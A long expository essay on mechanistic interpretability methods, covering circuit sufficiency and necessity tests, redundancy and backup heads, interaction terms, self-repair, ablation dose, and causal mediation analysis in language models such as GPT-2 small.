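With trained embeddings, a random network contains a subnetwork that imitates bigrams as well as the one in the trained model. The embeddings reached only 0.628 with no layer parameters added, so the search had found a useful selection among the random parameters. Finding a subnetwork in a trained model that is sufficient for a task is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it for that task.

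Removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model badly damaged its predictions, while removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the selected parameters matter. However, the removal experiment measured next-token prediction in general, so when Chang and Bergen describe the subnetworks as necessary and sufficient, "necessary" refers to that general behaviour and "sufficient" refers to bigram prediction. They do not claim that the full model makes bigram predictions on the way to its final answer.

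Adding or amplifying a direction carries a further risk, because the experimenter may choose a strength that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a later neuron responds only to signals above 5, and a component's signal never exceeds 2 on ordinary prompts. Multiplying the signal by 3 can raise it to 6, which triggers the neuron and may produce the behaviour, even though the component never triggers that neuron on ordinary prompts. Comparing the inserted value with the component's ordinary range would expose the problem. Swapping in a value from another real prompt avoids the most obvious cases, but that value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the run.

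Researchers disagree about how much such dormant routes matter. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which critics warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the resulting explanation can still predict and control the model. Both positions are reasonable, because a direction that can produce the behaviour is enough for control, but it belongs in an account of the mechanism only if the model normally uses it.

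Even if a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour at natural strengths, it may not be necessary, because other directions may also be sufficient. *Discovering Functionally Sufficient Projections with Functional Component Analysis* reports that, in small synthetic MLPs, several mutually orthogonal projections of the activations could each produce the same behaviour.

### Many sufficient circuits for one behaviour

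Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests lead to a unique explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They listed every subnetwork with a path from input to output and ran each as a standalone network. Of these, 85 classified all the validation data correctly.

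For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, with each gate's values required to match its neuron's activations. On average, they found 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network, counted across all its circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the larger survey covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

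The counts also overstate the variety of sufficient circuits, because adding an irrelevant neuron to one often gives another. At a threshold of 4, the five-component network has 15 sufficient sets but only four minimal ones. Choosing the smallest circuit still doesn't give a unique answer, since two of those four, {a, e} and {b, e}, tie for smallest with two members each. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring sparse circuits could not single out one explanation.

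It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so a network that must use its capacity for many tasks may allow fewer alternative explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last layers still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

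### Sufficiency and necessity tests of the same circuit

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, applied both kinds of test to one circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the IOI task with five pairs of names. For each pair, a search over all 336 attention heads and 28 MLPs chose up to six components whose clean values best restored the clean score in a corrupted run. Khemais then set the same components to zero and measured the effect on the clean prompt. The last column below gives the share of the score difference between the clean and corrupted prompts that remained when the components were set to zero in both runs.

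| Names | Recovery by patching | Gap between patching and ablation effects | Difference remaining after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 |

The effects of patching and zeroing never matched. The difference was most striking for Anna and Mike, where patching six components completely restored the clean score, but zeroing all six left 76% of the difference between the prompts. Other components must have been able to carry much of the same information. The circuits also varied with the names, and only one head appeared in all five. This is a small, single-author study of one task in one model, and Khemais calls the results mixed, but it is direct evidence that success in a patching test does not predict the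 result of an ablation.

Part of the gap is expected, because the effect of patching depends on the difference between a component's values on the two prompts, while the effect of zero ablation depends on its value on one of them. If a component outputs 5 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, patching changes its output by 1 and zeroing by 5. If it outputs 2 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, patching changes its output by 4 and zeroing by 2.

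In a study of grammatical agreement, Yao and colleagues got much closer results from the two tests. Their sentences came in pairs such as "The key to the cabinet", which requires "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which requires "are". The score G is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the first sentence's verb and the second's. They graded both properties:

necessity = (G on the first sentence − G after mean ablation) / G on the first sentence,

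sufficiency = (G on the first sentence − G after the swap) / (G on the first sentence − G on the second).

In Pythia-1B, a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head had a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. A single direction in that head's output reached about 71% on both measures.

The choice of replacement helps explain the agreement. The mean over singular and plural sentences lies about halfway between a component's two values, so the swap moves the component twice as far as the ablation does. The denominator for sufficiency is also twice as large. If the components' effects simply added up, the two percentages would be equal.

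Similar percentages can still lead to different yes-or-no answers. The intact circuit gave G = 3.48 on the first sentence and −3.48 on the second. Mean ablation lowered G to 0.76, so the model still preferred the right verb on average. The swap lowered it to −2.29, which reversed the preference. At a threshold of 0, the circuit is enough to make the model prefer the other verb but not necessary for it to prefer the right one. In an additive network, swapping a circuit reverses the preference if the circuit supplies more than half of the score, but ablating it removes the preference only if it supplies all of the score.

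### What a sufficiency claim has to specify

*ApproxBrain* treats sufficiency as a property of a full experimental specification, not of a circuit alone. The specification includes the model and its parameters, the behaviour, the intervention, the components that always stay in place, the metrics and the evaluation procedure. The paper's simulations of nervous systems show how much several of these choices matter.

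Which neurons were enough depended on the task and the permitted loss. With everything else held fixed, the best solutions for two tasks kept 155 and 149 neurons, but shared only three of the 11 that the search could have removed. When the loss was limited to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the published walking circuit of 148 neurons was the only one of its size to pass. At a limit of 0.10, different circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also passed.

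The paper also tests K alone. Each simulation must keep its interface (the input neurons that receive the stimulus and the motor neurons that supply the output) because there is no task without them. In a model of the fly's nerve cord, the interface alone kept the loss to 0.051, so any neurons added to it would have appeared sufficient at a limit of 0.10. In a model of the whole central nervous system, the interface alone failed every time, with a loss of 0.746. Adding 93 selected neurons reduced the loss to 0.462, which counts as sufficient only under a very loose limit.

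A complete claim about the sufficiency of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small includes the conditions of the test. The prompts come from the 15 templates, the model's MLPs are intact, and all attention heads outside the circuit are set to their mean values over prompts with three unrelated names. Under these conditions, the circuit's heads, at the token positions where they are active, retain 87% of the logit difference.

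## Redundancy: duplicates, backups and components that push back

Redundancy is the usual explanation when an ablation does less harm than expected. In the five-component network, a and b are redundant because either can supply the same 3 points. Researchers also use the word for backups that start to matter after another component is removed, and for components that carry similar information. These cases have different causes and need different tests.

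### Duplicates, backups and shared information

Two duplicate components are both active in the intact network. Suppose two heads each write a signal of size 3 and a later component passes on only the larger one. Removing either head leaves the score at 3, and removing both lowers it to 0. Now suppose one head writes 3 and the other is a backup that writes 3 only when the first is removed. Removing either head or both gives the same scores as before. Joint ablation, which removes both components at once, therefore doesn't distinguish a duplicate from a backup.

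Freezing the second head can show whether it is a duplicate or a backup. The experimenter removes the first head and holds the second at its output from the intact network. A duplicate was already writing 3, so the score stays at 3, whereas a backup was writing nothing, so the score falls to 0. Gong and colleagues used this test on the IOI heads.

Two components can also carry similar information even though neither can replace the other, for example because a later layer uses the output of only one. Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer with 16 attention heads in its main layers in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. The model classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider, by whether they came from a top quark. The average outputs of two first-layer heads, L0H1 and L0H2, had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction.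 Yet removing L0H1 alone lowered the logit difference by about 1.5, one of the two largest losses from any head, so L0H2 did not fully replace it. Similar averages are also weak evidence of shared information, because they don't show how the two heads respond to individual jets.

### The interaction term

If a network still works after losing either component but fails after losing both, that doesn't prove that one can replace the other. As with c and e, the damage from the two losses may simply add up to enough to make the network fail.

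The interaction, which is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, separates this case from true substitutes. For components i and j, it equals

v(N without i) + v(N without j) − v(N) − v(N without i and j).

| Pair | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| c and d | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
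| c and e | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| x and y, score with a floor | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The sum of the damage from removing each component separately leaves out the 3 points that either a or b can supply, and it counts the 2 points from c and d twice.

The last row comes from a different network, whose score is 3x + 3y − 2 but cannot fall below 0. Removing either x or y lowers the score by 3. Removing both would lower it by 6, but it reaches its floor after falling by 4. The interaction is therefore −2, as it is for c and d, although x and y contribute independently to the sum. Accuracy has a similar floor at the level of guessing. It also has a ceiling, which can produce a spurious positive interaction. If a model is far more confident than it needs to be, removing either component alone changes no answers, but removing both changes some.

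### Opposite readings of the same sign

Three studies from 2026 use the term "redundancy" for a negative interaction. Rai and Ganguly apply it to pairs of heads in their jet classifier. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, apply it to heads that affect sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the facts) in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, apply it to attention heads and MLP neurons in AlphaMed-8B, a language model trained on medical questions.

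| Study | Components removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and Ganguly | L0H1 and L0H2 | 2.24 | 0.73 |
| Rai and Ganguly | L0H1 and L1H3 | 3.01 | 2.57 |
| Jain and colleagues | L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Shreyas and colleagues | attention heads and MLP neurons | 7.63 | 5.82 |

Rai and Ganguly reason that when one head is removed, the other partly compensates by carrying a similar representation. But compensation should increase the interaction, as it does for a and b, because it reduces the damage from removing each head alone without changing the damage from removing both. A negative interaction does show that two removals destroy some of the same points, but this is also true of c and d, and neither of them is spare.

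A chain is a better explanation for L0H1 and L1H3. When Rai and Ganguly patched the output of L0H1, the output of L1H3 changed strongly, and they describe L1H3 as a relay that works only once earlier heads are in place. If L1H3 passes on what L0H1 supplies, removing L0H1 also removes part of L1H3's contribution, so adding up the damage from removing each head separately counts that part twice.

The sums that the study reports for different pairs imply that removing L0H1 alone does 1.51 of damage and removing L0H2 alone does 0.73. Removing both also does 0.73, so removing L0H2 as well as L0H1 appears to undo about half of the damage. In all four pairs of heads from the same layer, the joint damage matches the smaller of the two separate damages to within rounding. A bug that left one of the two heads in place would produce this pattern, so these four values are poor evidence of redundancy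 until someone rules this out.

The sycophancy result has a problem with its score. Jain and colleagues measured how far an ablation moved the model's next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has a size but no direction. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads each shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, removing both gives four times the divergence of removing one, which is twice the sum of the two separate divergences. If their shifts are equal and opposite, they cancel and the joint divergence is zero. So even when the heads' effects on the logits simply add, the joint divergence can be anywhere from 0 to 2 times the sum of the separate ones.

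All six head pairs that Jain and colleagues report fall within this range, from 0.16 for a pair they label "strongly redundant" to 1.74 for one they label "synergistic". In each of the three strongly redundant pairs, removing both heads changed the output less than removing one of them alone. Cancellation would explain this, but replacement would not, because removing a component and its substitute should do at least as much harm as removing the component alone.

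In AlphaMed-8B, removing the heads alone had an effect of 5.56, removing the neurons alone had an effect of 2.07, and the interaction was −1.81. Shreyas and colleagues warn that this is a single, unreplicated measurement. Even if it is replicated, the interaction would also be negative if the heads acted through the neurons.

A few more runs can separate the explanations. The experimenter can start with both components absent and restore one. Restoring a or b brings back all 3 points, while restoring c or d brings back none. Weaker ablations can reveal a floor. Halving x or y alone lowers the score by 1.5 points, and halving both lowers it by 3, so the interaction disappears. Halving c or d alone lowers the score by 1 point, and halving both lowers it by 1.5, so their interaction remains negative. If the score has no direction, as with the KL divergence, the experimenter has to repeat the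 experiment with a signed score such as the logit difference.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

An interaction is a single number whose sign can change with the background. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with three numbers for each component. These are the smallest and largest gains in score that adding the component produces in any background, and the gain it produces when no other component under study is present.

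- The unique part U is the smallest gain.
- The redundant part R is the gain alone minus the smallest gain.
- The synergistic part S is the largest gain minus the gain alone.

The three parts add up to a component's largest gain. In the five-component network, component a gains 3 alone and 0 when b is present, so its profile is U = 0, R = 3 and S = 0. Component c gains 0 alone and 2 when d is present, so its profile is U = 0, R = 0 and S = 2. Component e always gains 1, all of it unique. Components c and e have the same Shapley value but different profiles.

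The paper's main theoretical example is a function that returns 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Knowing two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output without the third. Aghilar and colleagues prove that some standard pairwise measures give zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +¼ or −¼. With squared error as the loss, their own method assigns each input only a synergistic part, equal to ½.

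They then applied the method to ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They mean-ablated the heads in all 1,024 combinations, on five sets of prompts, and scored each combination by the logit difference. The table covers seven of the ten heads.

| Head | Group | Gain alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 9.9 | name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
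| 10.0 | name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Heads 9.9 and 4.11 have almost no effect when tested alone, with gains of −0.05 and −0.02, but they add 0.53 and 0.44 in their best backgrounds. Aghilar and colleagues define the gain alone as the effect of keeping one head while the other nine are ablated. The small gains therefore don't show that removing 9.9 or 4.11 from the intact model would also have little effect, although the paper equates the gain alone with the result of ordinary single-head patching.

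The pairwise results fit the heads' known roles in the circuit. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 both detect the repeated name, and they had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Previous token head 4.11 supplies the induction head with its input, and this pair had a synergy of 0.282 and no redundancy. But in the background where that synergy appears, the joint damage is smaller than the sum of the individual damages, a pattern labeled redundancy in the three studies above.

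Even heads with the same label had more synergy than redundancy on average. Among the three name movers, synergy averaged 0.272 per pair and redundancy 0.165. Among the S-inhibition heads, the averages were 0.200 and 0.039. The ten heads in the decomposition did not include the eight backup name movers, so it can't show how far the backups replace the name movers.

The name "redundant part" can also mislead. A perfect substitute reduces a component's gain only to zero, but head 9.6 has a smallest gain of −1.214, which means that adding it lowers the logit difference in some background. Aghilar and colleagues link this value to backup behaviour, but most of the head's redundant part of 1.368 reflects harm rather than replacement. The smallest and largest gains come from just two of a head's 512 backgrounds, so the profile gives little information about typical backgrounds.

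### Self-repair, 2022 to 2024

The decomposition compares final scores, but much of the debate about redundancy concerns how the outputs of later components change after an ablation. Self-repair is the part of the score that these changes restore. Wang and colleagues reported it in the IOI circuit in 2022. When they removed the name movers, the backup heads contributed more to the right answer, and the negative name movers pushed against it less.

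In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect across whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, and named it the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs lower the logit of the token that is currently most likely. When ablating an earlier layer reduces that logit, the late MLPs lower it by less, which offsets part of the drop without any new component taking over.

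Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of the recovery to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the logits. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the rescaling magnifies what remains. They traced another part to a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head's effect, and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

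*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components respond to an earlier component's signal at the same fixed rate in the intact network and the ablated one. On this view, an ablation changes only how much signal the later components receive, and they don't react to the damage itself.

### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons that they call the core. Replacing the core neurons' values with those from the partner prompt removed 53% to 57% of the score.

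Suppose the core has the value a(x) on a prompt and a(x′) on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x) their difference. Overwriting the core with any value v then amounts to a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 is the core's own value, −1 is its partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither answer. Common ablations give different doses on different prompts. In the table below, the core's values are 5 and 1 on one pair of prompts and 4 and 3 on another, and its average over the reference set is 3.

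| Value written into the core | Dose, pair with 5 and 1 | Dose, pair with 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| its own value | +1 | +1 |
| the midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| the partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| the reference mean, 3 | 0 | −1 |
| zero | −1.5 | −7 |

Zero ablation here reverses the signal and enlarges it, especially when the two original values are close together. Mean ablation removes the signal from the first pair and fully reverses it in the second. An experimenter who averages over prompts therefore combines interventions of different strengths.

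### Counterweights

To measure how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another.

1. They set the core to dose λ on a prompt, let the rest of the network run, and record the score.
2. On the partner prompt, they set the core to the same distance from the midpoint on the opposite side, and record the activation of the later component r.
3. They repeat the first run with r overwritten by the activation from the second.

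r's contribution at that dose is the drop in score from the first run to the third. The core has the same value in both runs, so its direct effect on the score cancels. At a dose of 0, the core is also identical on the two prompts, so anything r still contributes must come from information that reached it by other routes.

The proposed law is that this contribution follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γ·λ,

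where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core and the slope γ is fixed. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. One with a negative slope is a counterweight, which works against it.

A counterweight can look like a repair. In a simple case, the core adds 5λ to the score and the counterweight adds −2λ, with no constant term.

| Dose | From the core | From the counterweight | Score | Removing the counterweight |
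|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 5 | −2 | 3 | raises the score by 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | changes nothing |
| −1 | −5 | +2 | −3 | lowers the score by 2 |

The core directly contributes 5 points, but setting its dose to 0 lowers the score by only 3, as though something had made up the other 2. At a dose of −1, the counterweight supports the right answer, so an experimenter who tested it only at that dose would mistake it for a backup. But the counterweight follows the same rule at every dose and couldn't produce the answer without the core.

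This network also has a positive interaction. Setting the core to 0 lowers the score by 3 points, and removing the counterweight raises it by 2, so the separate damages sum to 1. Removing both lowers the score by 3, which is 2 more than that sum. A positive interaction can therefore come from a component that opposes another as well as from one that replaces it. We can distinguish the two cases by removing each component alone, because removing a substitute from the intact network never improves the score.

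### Evidence for the straight line

Ahmad and colleagues used only the models' weights to choose which components to test, picking those that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The core could reach 81 of them. For each of these, they fitted a line to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with the same slope for true and false statements but a separate intercept for each. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

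The count of 68 shows only that most of these components respond to the core. A component that switches on after a loss would also have a non-zero slope, so the evidence for a straight line comes from other doses. With the lines already fitted, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines' out-of-sample R² (the share of variation they explained) ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model family, and the typical error was 9% of a component's full range of response.

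These are good predictions, but as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, the new doses lie between the ones used for fitting, and a gentle curve might have predicted the results equally well. The separate intercepts also matter, because without them the line predicted Mistral's results worse than a constant would have (an R² of −0.41). Beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off, so the law doesn't cover the extreme doses that zero ablation can produce.

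Two other results support the idea that the coupling exists before any ablation. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output direction tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Layer normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the cases checked. However, the weights predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as they predicted its slope, so they identify which components are connected to the core but don't establish the shape of the response.

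The intervention could reach ten heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behavior reported in 2022 occurred because a coupling that was already active was released.

### Standing coupling or recruited backup

A counterweight is defined only by its slope, so it may also help the right answer in the intact network. With an own part of 3 and a slope of −2, a component contributes 1 when the core is intact and 3 when the core's signal is gone, and this increase makes it a backup. The eight backup name movers fit this pattern, since Gong and colleagues found that they already contributed to the right answer in the intact model and contributed more after the removal. That favours a coupling that is always present, but two measurements, one before the removal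 and one after, can't distinguish a linear response from a switch.

The two accounts lead to different predictions for doses between +1 and 0. If a component is recruited only when the earlier signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat as the signal weakens, then rise once the signal falls below some level. If the component is always coupled to that signal, even a small weakening should change its contribution proportionally. Testing closely spaced doses in this range would show which account is right, but the published test includes only one, +½.

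The measurements would also have to keep prompts separate. Suppose a backup switches on abruptly, but at a different dose for each prompt, with the switching points spread evenly between +1 and −1. The average over prompts is then a straight line, even though the response on each prompt is a step. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages, so their data are compatible with abrupt switching on individual prompts.

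The size of the disturbance also matters, because their core carries little more than half of the effect, and a backup that responds only when nearly all of the signal is gone might never have switched on. In the models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when only one is weakened. A stricter test would weaken all three name movers of the IOI circuit together in small steps and plot each backup head's contribution on each prompt. If a contribution stayed flat and then rose suddenly, that would show that the head is recruited. A straight line on individual prompts would show that it was coupled to the name movers all along.

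## Mediating roles: what passes an effect on

A component is a mediator when it passes on part of the effect that an input or an earlier component has on the output. The relays in the dose experiment are mediators because they carry an earlier component's signal towards the output. When we call a component a mediator, we have to specify which cause's effect it passes on. For example, the same attention head can mediate the effect of swapping two names in a prompt but play no part in the effect of changing the prompt's language.

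### Total, direct and indirect effects

The definitions come from medicine and the social sciences. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that also hold in nonlinear systems. In one of Pearl's examples, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. The pill could therefore raise the risk directly and lower it indirectly, and the two effects could not be distinguished from the total effect alone.

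Let X be the input, with values 0 and 1, M the mediator and Y the output. M(x) is the value M takes when the input is x, and Y(x, m) is the output when the input is x and an experimenter sets M to m. Without any intervention, the output is Y(x), which equals Y(x, M(x)). The three effects, usually averaged over people or prompts, are

total effect = Y(1) − Y(0),

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0),

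natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0).

The direct effect is the change in the output when the input goes from 0 to 1 but the mediator keeps the value it had at 0. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the input stays at 0 but the mediator takes the value it would have had at 1.

An effect is "natural" if M takes a value it reaches by itself under one of the two inputs, and "controlled", in Pearl's terms, if the experimenter sets M. Suppose a drug works only together with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because the untreated patient takes no aspirin, but its controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero.

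### One mediator, two indirect effects

Suppose that M = X and Y = X + 2M + 3XM. There are four possible runs.

| Input X | Mediator M | Output Y | How the run comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no intervention |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | M removed from the X = 1 run |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | M inserted into the X = 0 run |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | no intervention |

The total effect is 6, but the natural direct effect of 1 and the natural indirect effect of 2 add up to only 3. Starting from the X = 1 run and giving M its value from the X = 0 run lowers Y from 6 to 1, an indirect effect of 5.

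If X = 1 is the clean prompt, the insertion is denoising and the removal is noising. Denoising gives an indirect effect of 2 and noising gives 5. Both results are correct because they measure different indirect effects of the same mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls them the "pure" and the "total" natural indirect effect, respectively.

The gap of 3 comes from the term 3XM, which adds to the output only when the direct route and the mediator both carry a 1. Its size is the mediated interaction,

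Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0) = 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3,

and the total effect is the sum 1 + 2 + 3. The sign is the reverse of the one used for joint ablations. Removing M costs 5 points, removing the direct route costs 4 and removing both costs 6, so the interaction between the two removals is 6 − 9 = −3. As with components c and d in the five-component network, each removal destroys the same 3 points.

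Pearl proved that the total effect splits exactly into a direct and an indirect effect if the two are measured in opposite directions. Here the split is either 1 + 5 or 4 + 2. In a linear network the direction makes no difference, and the mediated interaction is zero.

An effect can also consist entirely of mediated interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give the example of clownfish, which are all born male. In a group of males, one changes sex. The males give rise to the female, so she is a mediator between the group and its offspring, but her eggs also need a male to fertilise them. If Y were 3XM, denoising M would likewise give an effect of 0 and noising M an effect of 3.

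### From medicine to language models

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to gender bias in several language models, mainly versions of GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

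A neuron's direct effect was measured by changing "nurse" to "man" in the prompt while holding the neuron at the value it had with "nurse". Its indirect effect was measured by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it had with "man".

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads together matched the indirect effect of all 144. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, so there was little mediated interaction.

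In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues describe this as synergy, but measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio can produce such a gap even if the neurons act independently. If ten neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, an effect of 1,023. The ten contributions would add up if the effect were measured on the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the neurons depend on one another.

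### How far the two indirect effects diverge

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the denoising and noising indirect effects of every attention head in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All are older and smaller than the leading models of 2026. For each task, they ranked the heads by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. The results for GPT-2 small depended strongly on how much the two prompts differed.

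| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | the names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | a word that indicates gender | 0.603 |
| Predicting a later year | a more substantial change | 0.513 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger models the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for IOI (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for the task with years (GPT-2 XL). Terms also vary between papers, so readers have to check which effect a term refers to. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the denoising effect, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the noising effect.

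They proved that the mediated interaction is a product of three things: how far the mediator moves between the prompts, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and how strongly the later layers curve in between. In the example with X and M, the product is 1 · 1 · 3. A one-word change moves the mediator and the bypass only a little, so the interaction is small, which explains why direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect when Vig and colleagues swapped a pronoun. The interaction also vanishes where the later layers respond linearly. It was practically zero in 99 of 129 small benchmark transformers compiled from hand-written programs, so good results on those benchmarks are little evidence that a method can handle the interaction.

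In GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the name mover head 9.9 had the largest effect of any head under denoising (2.575) but only the twelfth largest under noising (0.294). Inserting the head's output into a run without the answer helps a great deal, but removing it from the intact run does little harm, which suggests that other heads can supply most of the same effect.

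The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads showed the reverse pattern. Noising ranked all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranked only head 5.5 that high, with an effect of 0.020. Restoring one of these heads has almost no effect while the heads that work with it still have corrupted values. Someone using only denoising would have concluded that nearly all of these heads mediate nothing.

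The mediated interaction measures a head's relation to the rest of the model as a whole, so it doesn't show which components the head interacts with. Three of the backup name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have a negative mediated interaction, as expected of heads that stand in for the name movers. Yet their effects changed by at most 0.02 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated the name movers. The same ablation raised the effect of backup head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, although that head had almost no mediated interaction.

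Whether a head mediates an effect also depends on which two prompts are compared. If the names are only swapped, both prompts contain a repeated name, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. If the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names instead, head 5.5 ranks second.

### Components that resemble mediators

A component can matter to the output, or carry information about the input, without mediating the input's effect. Take a network whose output is

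Y = C + 2·G·M.

M and D both copy the input X, but nothing later in the network reads D. C is always 4 and G is always 1. The output is 4 when X = 0 and 6 when X = 1, so the total effect of X is 2.

| Component | Value at X = 0 and X = 1 | Loss when zeroed at X = 1 | Loss when patched from the X = 0 run | Effect of X after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, a mediator | 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C, a constant contributor | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
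| D, an unused copy | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| G, a gate | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

C causes the largest loss when zeroed, but its value is the same for both inputs, so it cannot carry the difference between them. GPT-2 small appears to contain heads like this. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads through which a number in the prompt influences the output. Corrupting heads 5.6 and 6.1 made the model less likely to continue with a number, but replacing their outputs with those from a prompt containing a different number had no effect. The two heads seem to make the model more likely to output a number without conveying which one.

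D holds perfect information about X, so a probe (a classifier trained to read a property from activations) would recover X from D without error. This would show only that D contains the information. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusals. If a probe on some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may compute it elsewhere.

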